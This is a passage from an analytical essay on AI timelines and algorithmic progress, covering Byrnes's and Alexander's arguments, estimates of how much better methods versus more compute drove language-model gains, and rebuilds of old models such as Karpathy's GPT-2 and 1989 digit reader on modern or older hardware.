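Byrnes also thinks language models learn in a fundamentally different way from brains, by imitating what people have written. This makes them capable quickly, but he thinks it naturally limits them to existing human knowledge. People do more than imitate. For example, when deaf children in Nicaragua came together without a shared language, they created a new sign language with its own grammar. Byrnes compares brain-like learning to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go solely by playing against itself. Such a system has to reach human level without help, but can then surpass it with little extra effort.

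Byrnes expects a method like this to reach human level from random weights with a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. He thinks one gaming card might be enough both to train the system and to run it. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do a thousandth of that, 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, in about five weeks at its full rated speed. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a human brain does 400 times as much computing in a lifetime. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must do much less useful computing than Carlsmith thinks, or the new method must be much more efficient than the brain. Byrnes points out that older network designs follow different scaling curves from transformers, which is a reason to expect some change in the relationship between compute and performance. But at ordinary sizes those curves differ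 by far less than a factor of a thousand, and he mostly presents that number as his own guess.

Several readers challenged the evidence from the cortex. One cited the researcher Beren Millidge, who has written that machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's secrets. The same reader noted that several newer designs match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most of the gains come from scale. Another replied that the bottleneck could just as well be the general approach these designs share. A third suspected that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that language models lack something like the older brain structures beneath the cortex. In that case, AGI might be a language model with a few additions, and existing investments in scale would not be wasted.

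Others questioned the word "simple" because the brain is much messier than a transformer. Byrnes means that the method must fit in the genome, which is a fair argument that it is compact compared with an adult's knowledge. But the genome's hundreds of megabytes leave room for a very complicated design, and even a compact design can take decades to find.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to explain how a simple idea could stay hidden. It had gone unproved since 1859 despite a million-dollar prize, and he thought its proof might turn out to be elegant. In November 2026 mathematicians proved it with the help of AI. His point that ideas are hard to find still stands, but the example is now awkward for him, because a system that helps prove an old conjecture has gone beyond imitating existing knowledge. One commenter had expected this when he asked whether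 reinforcement learning on checkable problems would get past the limit Byrnes described. Byrnes's own test of AGI, however, is whether an AI can plan a company, found it and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without any help from people, which a proof checker can't grade.

### Would a missing idea mean a long wait?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that AGI is not necessarily far away if it needs a new idea, as people often assume. He grants for the sake of argument that language models will never be enough, and considers how much of the technology behind them would have to be replaced. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace the language model, while Marcus would combine insights from deep learning with something else. The missing idea might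 therefore be about as big an advance as the transformer, or at most as big as modern deep learning.

Alexander estimates the wait for another major advance with Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In the form he uses, the chance of waiting at least another t years is T ÷ (T + t). The transformer appeared nine years earlier, in 2017, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 1 − 9 ÷ (9 + 3) = 25%. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives a 25% chance of an advance that large within about five years. The chance reaches 50% after nine years for an advance as large as the transformer and after sixteen for one as large as deep learning.

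Alexander expects the actual wait to be shorter, because the field has far more researchers than it had in 2017 and AI itself is starting to help. He also expects a shorter delay between finding an idea and using it. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They already have the data centres, and could quickly give a promising design enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. Although his essay is about timing, his argument implies that current hardware is sufficient and only the idea is missing.

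Lindy's law is a very rough guide. It bases a forecast on a single date and ignores what the missing idea is and whether anyone is close to it. The forecast also depends on which advances count as equally large. If the reasoning models of 2024 count, the same formula gives even odds of the next advance within two years. If AGI needs three separate ideas, the wait could be much longer. Still, Alexander is arguing only that a missing idea doesn't justify confidence in a long delay, and the calculation is good enough to support that.

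His prediction about what happens next is more doubtful. He argues that when an old method stopped turning compute into results, a new paradigm has usually let scaling continue. If language models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try proposals they already have, and then progress from the same point at the same rate. That is plausible if the new method needs about as much compute as the old one. If Byrnes is right that it needs a thousandth as much, the world would already have far more hardware than it needed when someone found it. Byrnes expects the step from an apparently irrelevant method to superintelligence to take no more than about two years, and thinks tens of thousands of people or groups would have enough hardware to attempt it.

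## How much of AI's progress has come from better methods?

We can only guess how much computing power a new idea would save in building AGI, but past ideas offer some guidance. By the best-known estimate, better methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient in roughly a decade, which accounts for about two fifths of their progress, with more compute accounting for the rest. Later experiments suggest that most of the efficiency gain is available only to developers who use a great deal of compute, so the estimate is less encouraging for building AGI on cheap hardware than it first appears.

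### Measuring a method in units of compute

Researchers usually measure a better method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to give the same benefit without it. Suppose the old way of training a model needs 10²² FLOP to reach a certain loss, and a new way needs 2 × 10²¹ to reach the same loss. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²² ÷ (2 × 10²¹) = 5. If a second improvement has a gain of 3, and neither improvement changes the other's effect, their combined gain is 5 × 3 = 15.

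The gain may also depend on how good a model the developer wants. Suppose reaching a much lower loss takes 10²⁴ FLOP with the old method and 5 × 10²² with the new one. The same new method now gives a gain of 20. The improvement is scale-dependent, so someone who tests it only on small models will underestimate it.

### The estimate of 22,000

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathers published and new test results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the Chinchilla formula, assumes that better methods make each weight and each token count for a constant percentage more every year, and finds the percentages that best fit the results.

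Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of about 22,000 from 2014 to 2023. They estimated that training compute grew about a millionfold over the same years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that it grew about ten-millionfold.

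With the lower figure, models improved as much as if developers had kept the old methods and used 22 billion times more compute. That is about 10.3 tenfold increases, of which methods supplied 4.3, or 42%. With the higher figure, the share from methods is 38%. Ho and colleagues also calculated the shares by averaging how much each factor lowers the loss across the different orders in which the factors could be added. That put the share from methods at only 5% to 40%.

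Their data didn't directly show the total gain of 22,000, or even a gain of 10,000, because early researchers didn't train old designs with enormous amounts of compute. They also warned that some innovations probably help only at large scale, and said they had no compelling evidence that modern methods would let a tiny model match a huge one. Their approach also can't separate the effects of better methods from those of better training text.

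Another problem, raised by Whitfill (2025) in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that developers don't choose their compute and data at random. A company with an unusually good method may also collect the most data. Estimates will then attribute some of the method's effect to the data, and understate how fast methods are improving. But a company whose method is good enough to beat its rivals with a modest amount of data may see no reason to collect more. In that case, estimates will understate the value of data and overstate the contribution of methods.

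Whitfill showed with simulated data that the error could be large in either direction. When methods actually improved by 45% a year, the estimate could be 16.5% or 93%, depending on whether the developers with better methods used more data or less. He suspected that Ho and colleagues' estimate from real data overstated progress in methods. In experiments that hold the method fixed, loss falls with data according to an exponent of about 0.37, whereas their fit gave about 0.04. They calculate the rate of progress by dividing by that exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high.

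Whitfill called this "very much a first-pass argument", since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold correction also seems too large. Dividing a compounding growth rate by nine across the whole estimate would reduce the total gain from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold (the ninth root of 22,000), and experiments have found gains larger than 3-fold even in very small models.

### Removing innovations one at a time

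Whitfill recommended experiments in which researchers set the compute and the method themselves. Gundlach and colleagues ran such experiments. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, about 1/50,000 the size of GPT-3. They replaced one part at a time with an older or simpler alternative, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is an easy target, because a model at that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of only about 0.5%.

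| Newer method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule that adapts the size of each weight's adjustments, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent the position of each token | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer non-linear function | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for shrinking the adjustments as training goes on | less than 1.05 |

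These gains are modest, and later comparisons have generally found smaller gains than the papers that introduced such methods reported. The gains also overlap. Multiplying the separate gains between an LSTM (the transformer's predecessor) and a modern transformer gives a 21.7-fold total, but the team found only a 7.9-fold gain when it compared the two designs directly. Four changes made since the first transformers should together have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave only 1.33-fold.

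Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design are suited to one another. A modern car with the engine of a Model T Ford may run worse than a Model T did, because nothing else in the car fits that engine. Judging the modern engine by that swap would therefore overrate it. For the same reason, forecasts that multiply the gains from separate papers are likely to be too high.

The experiments left out some important improvements, so the team took estimates of their effects from other studies. Better training text might contribute a factor of 3, mixture of experts a factor of 2, and better ways of dividing text into tokens a factor of 1.6. Multiplied by the 7.9 measured in the experiments, these give a total of about 76. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 290 times that total.

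### Gains that grow with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and must compress everything it has read into a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at each earlier token directly. The team trained LSTMs with up to about 20 million weights and transformers with up to 29 million. As they set harder targets, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times to 29 times.

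They fitted a curve to each design, where C is training compute in FLOP:

- modern transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 ÷ C^0.093
- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 ÷ C^0.067

The small difference between the exponents has a large effect over a wide range of compute. The table shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer, according to the two formulas.

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Loss | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
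|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 5.4 | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 10¹⁷ | 4.2 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 37 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.4 | 2 × 10²¹ | 220 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 2.7 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute makes the same set of ideas about six times more valuable, even if nobody invents anything new. The last row is the amount of compute that the team took as typical of 2023. With unrounded constants, they put the total gain there at 3,360 and divided it up like this:

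| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they measured | 2.6 | 12% |

DeepMind made the second change with Chinchilla. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised putting most extra compute into larger models, but following that advice becomes more wasteful as compute budgets grow. So the two largest gains both depend on scale, and together they account for 88% of the total.

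Better text and the other untested improvements could plausibly account for the remaining factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Even if all these improvements help small models as much as large ones, the two scale-dependent changes would still make up about 70% of the full 22,000.

Gundlach and colleagues' total depends on a very long extrapolation. By the 6 × N × D rule, their largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, and they extrapolate to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 65,000 times as much. If the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP stay fixed, varying the measured difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total gain between 485 and 35,860. Ho and colleagues' figure is within that range, so the experiments don't really contradict it, but the two studies differ on where the gain came from. Ho and colleagues credited the transformer with a gain of only about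 7, using a formula in which it lowers the removable part of the loss by a fixed proportion at every scale.

The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to tune large transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling up LSTMs. They adjusted the learning rate separately for each design and checked that a two-layer LSTM did no better than a one-layer one, but they concede that a more thorough search might narrow the gap. On the other hand, their models read only 128 tokens at a time, and Ho and colleagues note that transformers may show a larger advantage on longer passages. Gundlach's team observed the gap grow from 7.9 to 29, so that growth is fairly solid, but the factor of 352 is much less certain.

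Earlier work on image recognition had hinted at this. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated how fast the compute needed for a given accuracy was falling. It halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and in less than a month for 88%. Erdil and Besiroglu rightly concluded that an estimate based on a single target is unreliable, but the pattern is also what one would expect if new methods help most at the highest accuracies.

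### Can anyone separate ideas from hardware?

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the best ideas of the period mainly benefited people who had a lot of compute. The team estimates that for models trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, methods may have improved only 20-fold in about ten years. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, gives a 32-fold improvement over a decade. Someone training small models would therefore have gained more from new chips than from new ideas, while the largest developers gained a factor of thousands from the ideas.

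It is hard to say how much of the progress came from better methods and how much from more compute. At today's scale, matching the transformer with LSTMs would have been unaffordable. But if compute had stayed at 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer would have looked like only a useful sixfold saving in compute. Most of its eventual value came from combining it with more compute, so any rule for dividing that value between the two is arbitrary. Irpan's estimate that compute supplied about 80% of progress by 2024 has this problem, and so do the percentages calculated from Ho and colleagues' results.

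The measured rate of progress in methods also depends on the design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its recipe. Its methods seem to improve by about 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. With an ordinary transformer as the baseline, there is no improvement, because mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 2 at every scale. The 63% rate therefore wouldn't mean that the developer could match its current models with less compute next year.

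Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accept that progress has favoured large scales and show how much this could matter. Economists often assume that capability equals the quality of the methods times the amount of compute, or A × T, so that doubling either doubles the result. Cunningham and colleagues offer an extreme alternative:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

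Suppose A and T are both 100, which gives a capability of 10,000. Doubling A alone changes nothing, because the better methods need more compute to have any effect. Doubling T alone gives 20,000, and doubling both gives 40,000. The paper doesn't claim that real methods depend this heavily on compute, but the evidence from LSTMs and transformers suggests that they do to some extent.

They also suggest a very different explanation for the same evidence. Perhaps researchers found methods that work best at large scale because compute was growing and they wanted such methods. Few people would spend years on a design that needs a computer nobody has, and they couldn't test it if they did. Similarly, few people at rich companies try to get the most out of a small fixed budget when next year's will be several times larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that make better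 use of small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

This explanation is plausible, and it would be good news for people who hope to build AGI on cheap hardware. If it is right, the record reflects what researchers were looking for, and they could have missed other improvements. Cunningham and colleagues give some support for it elsewhere in the paper, where they say that better methods cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level of loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain any of that reduction. It is also far larger than the factor of 2.6 that Gundlach and colleagues credit to newer transformer components. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because training time also falls when software makes better use of a chip, and the 700 includes three more years of work. But the larger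 figure does suggest that methods can improve a great deal when the target is modest and fixed.

The same figure doesn't show that such improvements could continue until a small machine could train an AGI. GPT-2's level is a very low target by now, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, far more than any model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know what the field would have discovered if its compute had stopped growing in, say, 2015.

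### An estimate from benchmark scores

All the language-model estimates so far measure how well a model predicts text, so they leave out gains from fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models alone improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, although it made the models more expensive to run.

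Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to capture some of this using test scores. A single test is a poor way to compare old and new models, because old models score nearly zero on new tests and new models get nearly everything right on old ones. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability number and each test a difficulty number, choosing the numbers that best predicted the scores. If a model's capability equals a test's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they weren't given the same tests, as long as scores from other models link those tests.

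They estimated progress in methods in two steps:

1. They looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, the models differ in size but share a training recipe, so differences in capability should come from compute. On average, multiplying compute by about 2.7 raised capability by 0.168.
2. They measured how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra compute would explain. The answer was 0.297. Matching that by compute alone would take a factor of 2.7 raised to the power 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 6.

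So the training compute needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year, roughly twice the rate in the study of text prediction, as expected if improvements after pretraining also matter. But the first step rests on only three model families. Two of them imply a rate of 4 or 5 a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, for unknown reasons. Allowing for statistical error as well, the rate could be anywhere from 1 (no progress) to 50. The estimate also assumes that progress is the same at every scale, because there wasn't enough data to test this.

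| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, small models | about 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, at their 2023 level of compute | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Scores on many tests | 6 (range 1 to 50) |

The comparison with the biological anchors depends heavily on which of these rates is right. If methods improved threefold a year, GPT-6 Astra's training came to a fifteenth of Cotra's median for the short-horizon anchor. At 2.1-fold a year, it came to less than a hundredth. At sixfold, it came to four times the median, and that anchor would begin to look too low. Estimates of progress in methods aren't yet precise enough to determine which rate is correct.

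### Why the price of a given score falls faster still

The fastest rates of progress come from price data. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports a September 2026 study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The prices of electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell that quickly.

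Better methods explain only part of this 13-fold yearly fall in price, because chips also get cheaper and companies cut their profit margins when competitors appear. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score on science and mathematics tests fell 5 to 10 times a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can download and run. Competition should keep the price of these models close to the cost of running them, so falling margins matter much less. Finally, they divided by the fall in chip prices, which left about a threefold yearly improvement from methods. Cheaper chips and lower margins together must therefore account for a factor of roughly 2 to 3.

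The same split may not apply to Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, which covers a longer period and a different set of tests. The rate also varies greatly with the target score. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and wrote more reasoning before they answered. About half the measured progress on the science test coincided with higher spending on running the models.

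These are also prices for using a model. They don't necessarily track the cost of training one, because developers often use extra compute to train a small model so that it will be cheap to run.

Another reason for caution is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The small model can be very good for its price, but only because somebody has already paid to train the large one. *The Price of Progress* counts distillation as a better method in its threefold figure, along with better data and mixture of experts, but doesn't estimate its share separately. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its sixfold estimate because their own training compute doesn't include all the compute behind them. Subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't give the effect of distillation, because the first is about the cost of running models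 and the second is about training them.

Copying is probably one reason why estimates of "catch-up" progress, or how quickly it becomes cheaper for others to match an existing model, tend to be so high. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a rate of 60 per year. A commenter calculated that some of the trends behind it imply a 16- to 26-fold drop each year, which they found reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but too high as a measure of progress in methods. A developer that is catching up knows the target is possible, can learn from published techniques, and can often train on the leading model's answers. The first developer to build an AGI would have none of those advantages, so its costs are likely to fall much more slowly than the cost of matching last year's model.

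## Could today's methods have worked on older computers?

If a shortage of ideas held AI back in the past, modern methods should get far more out of old computers and old budgets than researchers managed at the time. People have tested this by rebuilding old systems with modern methods. These methods make old achievements much cheaper to reproduce, but so far nobody has matched a 2026 model's abilities on an old machine.

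### A digit reader from 1989

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from zip codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images, each 16 by 16 pixels. Training took three days on a Sun workstation. The network misread 102 of 2,007 test images, or 5%.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, rebuilt the network in 2022. The original images are lost, so he shrank images from a similar collection. His copy trained in 90 seconds on a laptop and made 82 errors. He then asked how much better he could have done in 1989 with the same number of images and nearly the same network. He made these changes one after another, keeping each as he went:

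| Change | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|
| None (the copy of the 1989 network) | 82 |
| A loss suited to choosing between categories | 87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 72 |
| Shifting training images by up to one point, for variety | 43 |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and a simpler non-linear function | 32 |

The first change made the test result slightly worse because the network began to memorise its training images, and the last two reduced the memorising. Together the changes removed about 60% of the errors but needed almost four times as much computing, so the Sun would have taken nearly 12 days.

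Karpathy also tried the old methods with 50,000 images, about seven times as many as in the original training set, and got 54 errors. Judging by the number of images processed, this took about 30 times the original computing, which would have meant three months on the Sun workstation. In this case, better methods clearly removed more errors per unit of computing than more data did. Using both brought the errors down to 24.

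After that he ran out of easy improvements. A tiny transformer for images couldn't match the older design, and several other modern inventions help mainly in much larger networks. He concluded that going much further would take a larger network, and so a bigger computer. His results may look slightly better than they should, since he checked each change against the same small set of test images.

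The 1989 network was so small that even the PDP-10 could probably have trained it. The original run took about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. With the images kept on disk and ten instructions per operation, a PDP-10 would have needed about a week for that run, or just under a month for Karpathy's improved version. So McCarthy's claim that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough was probably true for reading digits.

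### Retraining GPT-2 for $43

OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is a harder test. Training the original took a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors and cost about $43,000, according to Karpathy's figures, quoted in Willison (2026). In January 2026 Karpathy's nanochat project trained a slightly better model in 3.04 hours on eight H100 chips, for about $73. He compared the two using CORE, which combines scores from 22 tests.

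By March, a different training text and other changes had cut the training time to 2.02 hours. AI agents then spent two days finding about 20 further improvements that cut it to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). At Karpathy's rate of $24 an hour for the eight chips, a run of that length costs $43, a thousandth of the 2019 cost.

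Karpathy's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* credits the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data, without saying how much came from each. Figures collected by Hans Gundlach in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* allow a rough split. He lists the TPU v3 at 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for $8 an hour. An H100 does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ at the same 16-bit precision for $3 an hour. If GPT-2 was trained on 100 billion tokens, as Karpathy believes, it took about 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Karpathy's January run took 4.3 × 10¹⁹.

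| Source of the saving, 2019 to January 2026 | Factor |
|---|---|
| More operations per dollar from newer chips | 6 |
| Fewer operations, through better methods and text | 21 |
| Using more of each chip's capacity | 4.5 |
| Total | about 600 |

Newer chips therefore account for a factor of only about 6, and everything else for nearly 100. If programmers could have kept the 2019 processors equally busy, the newer recipe would have needed about two hours on them instead of a week. The middle figure could easily be three times too high or too low, because OpenAI never said exactly how long it trained GPT-2. But correcting it would raise one of the last two factors and lower the other by the same proportion, without changing the factor for chips.

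We can also keep compute roughly fixed and see how much better a model the new methods produce. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes a model that one person trained in the evenings, using rented chips for the final run. Training its 3.8 billion weights on 65 billion tokens took about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than twice the estimate for GPT-2. The model scored 0.384 on CORE, where guessing earns 0 and a perfect score is 1, compared with 0.257 for GPT-2. A well-staffed lab could surely do better with the same compute, but this result is far from a leading model of 2026.

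### Which ideas saved the most?

In a separate contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use eight H100s to train the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28 on web text as fast as possible. Because the chips stay the same, the contest isolates the effect of better software and methods.

The time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes in March 2026, a 31-fold improvement. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set in that period. Ideas that entrants imported directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, ideas they adapted by 3.0, and ideas they invented by 1.6. Most records came from modest changes. For example, switching to a newly released library for attention made training 30% faster.

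The contest's best-known invention was Muon, a rule for adjusting weights that stops a few large patterns from dominating each adjustment. Developers later used it in much larger models, including Kimi K2. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, says some of its other tricks probably won't transfer so well to larger models. Gundlach found slightly larger gains on the small model than on a medium-sized one. He estimates that nearly all the improvement came from doing fewer operations, and that other software improvements added a factor of only about 1.1.

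METR also clarifies the 700-fold reduction in training time that Cunningham and colleagues cite for 2019 to 2026. Parker Whitfill's estimate of a 707-fold reduction includes gains from using chips better, such as calculating with less precise numbers. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of only about 1.6 or 1.7 a year, or about 27 to 41 over seven years.

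In October 2026 the record dropped from 39.9 seconds to 6.7, and a run that short would cost less than five cents at Karpathy's rate. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes the method. The computer that holds the eight H100s also has ordinary processors (CPUs), which had been mostly idle. Brunborg used them to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, listing which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The network receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

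The hints greatly improve predictions of text that repeats. On passages such as quotations from *Moby-Dick*, the loss fell from between 3.4 and 4.6 to less than 0.2, though most of the overall gain came from ordinary phrases. Because the new model reaches the target loss partly by looking things up, it may not match GPT-2 at tasks where the table doesn't help. The record is real progress at predicting text, but weaker evidence that anyone can now train a model with GPT-2's abilities in 6.7 seconds.

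### The large models behind small ones

Some small recent models also outperform much larger old ones. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released in April 2024, has 3.8 billion weights and can run on a phone. It scored 69% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% and the original GPT-4 scored 86%. Training Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's training compute.

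A multiple-choice exam somewhat overstates a small model's ability. Microsoft acknowledged that Phi-3-mini is too small to store many facts and does poorly on trivia. Still, its 25-point lead over a model with 46 times as many weights is hard to explain without better methods and data.

But, as with distillation, the compute count for training Phi-3-mini leaves out the compute that went into the other models that generated part of its training text. A developer in 2009 with a perfect description of Phi-3-mini's design would still have had no models to generate that text.

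The same problem affects the cheap versions of GPT-2. Karpathy credits part of his saving to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. To build it, researchers used Llama 3 70B to grade hundreds of thousands of pages, then trained a small program to imitate those grades and pick the best pages from the web. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 150,000 times as much as Karpathy's January run used.

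Counting all of that against one small model would be unfair, because Llama had many other uses and anyone can reuse the finished collection. People could also have chosen good textbooks and encyclopaedias themselves, but they could not have used Llama on an old computer.

### A year on an old supercomputer

How good a language model could someone have trained on a supercomputer of the 1990s or 2000s, knowing what researchers know now? A rough estimate needs several assumptions:

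- The whole machine works on one training run for a year without breaking down.
- Training reaches 30% of the machine's speed on Linpack, the test used to rank supercomputers. Linpack consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, as training does.
- The model trains on 20 tokens per weight, the ratio from the Chinchilla paper.
- Memory and the connections between processors are adequate, and the text is ready to use.

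Training a model with N weights on 20 tokens per weight takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations, so a given amount of compute can train a model with N = √(compute / 120) weights.

| Supercomputer | Linpack speed (FLOP/s) | Training compute in a year (FLOP) | Weights | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (1997) | 1.1 × 10¹² | 10¹⁹ | 290 million | 6 billion |
| Blue Gene/L (2005) | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 4.7 billion | 94 billion |
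| Jaguar (2009) | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.7 × 10²² | 12 billion | 240 billion |

ASCI Red could have trained the smallest GPT-2 in about nine months, even without the speedrun's improvements. Training that model's 124 million weights on 10 billion tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Matching the full GPT-2 with Karpathy's January recipe would have taken the same machine about four years. Blue Gene/L could have repeated Vergnes's run in seven months.

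Jaguar might have managed something like GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues' estimates suggest that methods have improved between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, training a model as good as GPT-3 would now take between 4 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOP. Jaguar would have needed between three months and a year and a half to do this, so GPT-3 could perhaps have arrived about ten years early.

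Enough training text probably existed. The original Google search engine had collected 24 million web pages by 1998, and in 2007 Google's researchers built a language model from 2 trillion tokens. But recent training methods use large models to pick out the best pages, and nobody had such a model then, so the estimates that rely on these methods are somewhat optimistic.

The 30% is the shakiest assumption. These machines had thousands of processors with little memory each, so a network would have had to be split across them, and the processors would have had to exchange results constantly. At 3%, every run would take ten times as long. The estimate also covers only one successful run and none of the failed ones. Governments had bought these machines for other research, including simulations of nuclear weapons, so a team would have needed a very persuasive case to use one for a whole year.

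Even on these generous assumptions, the old machines are far too slow for current training runs. Jaguar would need about 57,000 years to do as many operations as went into GPT-6 Astra. On Carlsmith's central estimate, it would need 60 years to match the computing of one human childhood. Jaguar would have been fast enough if AGI could be trained with a thousandth of that childhood estimate, as Byrnes's view of brain-like learning might allow, but no method in use in 2026 is known to come close to that efficiency.

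A PDP-10, running a million operations a second, would take well over a million years to repeat Karpathy's January run. So McCarthy can be right about such a machine only if a good enough program is nothing like a modern language model.

### The hardware lottery

All these estimates assume today's methods, so they may understate what older computers could have done with other methods. Researchers developed today's methods on graphics chips and kept the ones that ran well there. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, the critic of scaling laws, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if another idea is better.

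Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had the essential ingredients by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation and the kind of image network LeCun used. But neural networks need enormous numbers of simple multiplications that can be done in parallel, and ordinary processors did them one after another. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good at doing them in parallel. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did comparable work with a handful of graphics chips.

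Success then reinforces itself, because chip makers design for the methods already in use, and an idea that runs badly on those chips looks slow and expensive in every comparison. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, which are meant to track how the parts of an object fit together. Some of their operations are hard to express as the large matrix multiplications that AI chips do best. A researcher can still test such an idea at a small scale, but making a new chip for it costs tens of millions of dollars and takes years.

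Brunborg's record is a small example of what people can miss. Entrants had spent more than two years speeding up the work on the graphics chips while leaving the CPUs beside them mostly idle. Once he used the CPUs for work that suited them, the training time fell by 83%. Tables of this kind are much older than graphics chips, and a supercomputer of the 1990s could have used one.

Hooker's argument makes it more plausible that good designs for old or unusual hardware remain undiscovered. It doesn't show how good those designs would be, and some ideas are neglected because they don't work. It also weakens the case that AGI could be built on existing chips, because the missing idea might need hardware that nobody has built.

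## Can better ideas be found without more computing power?

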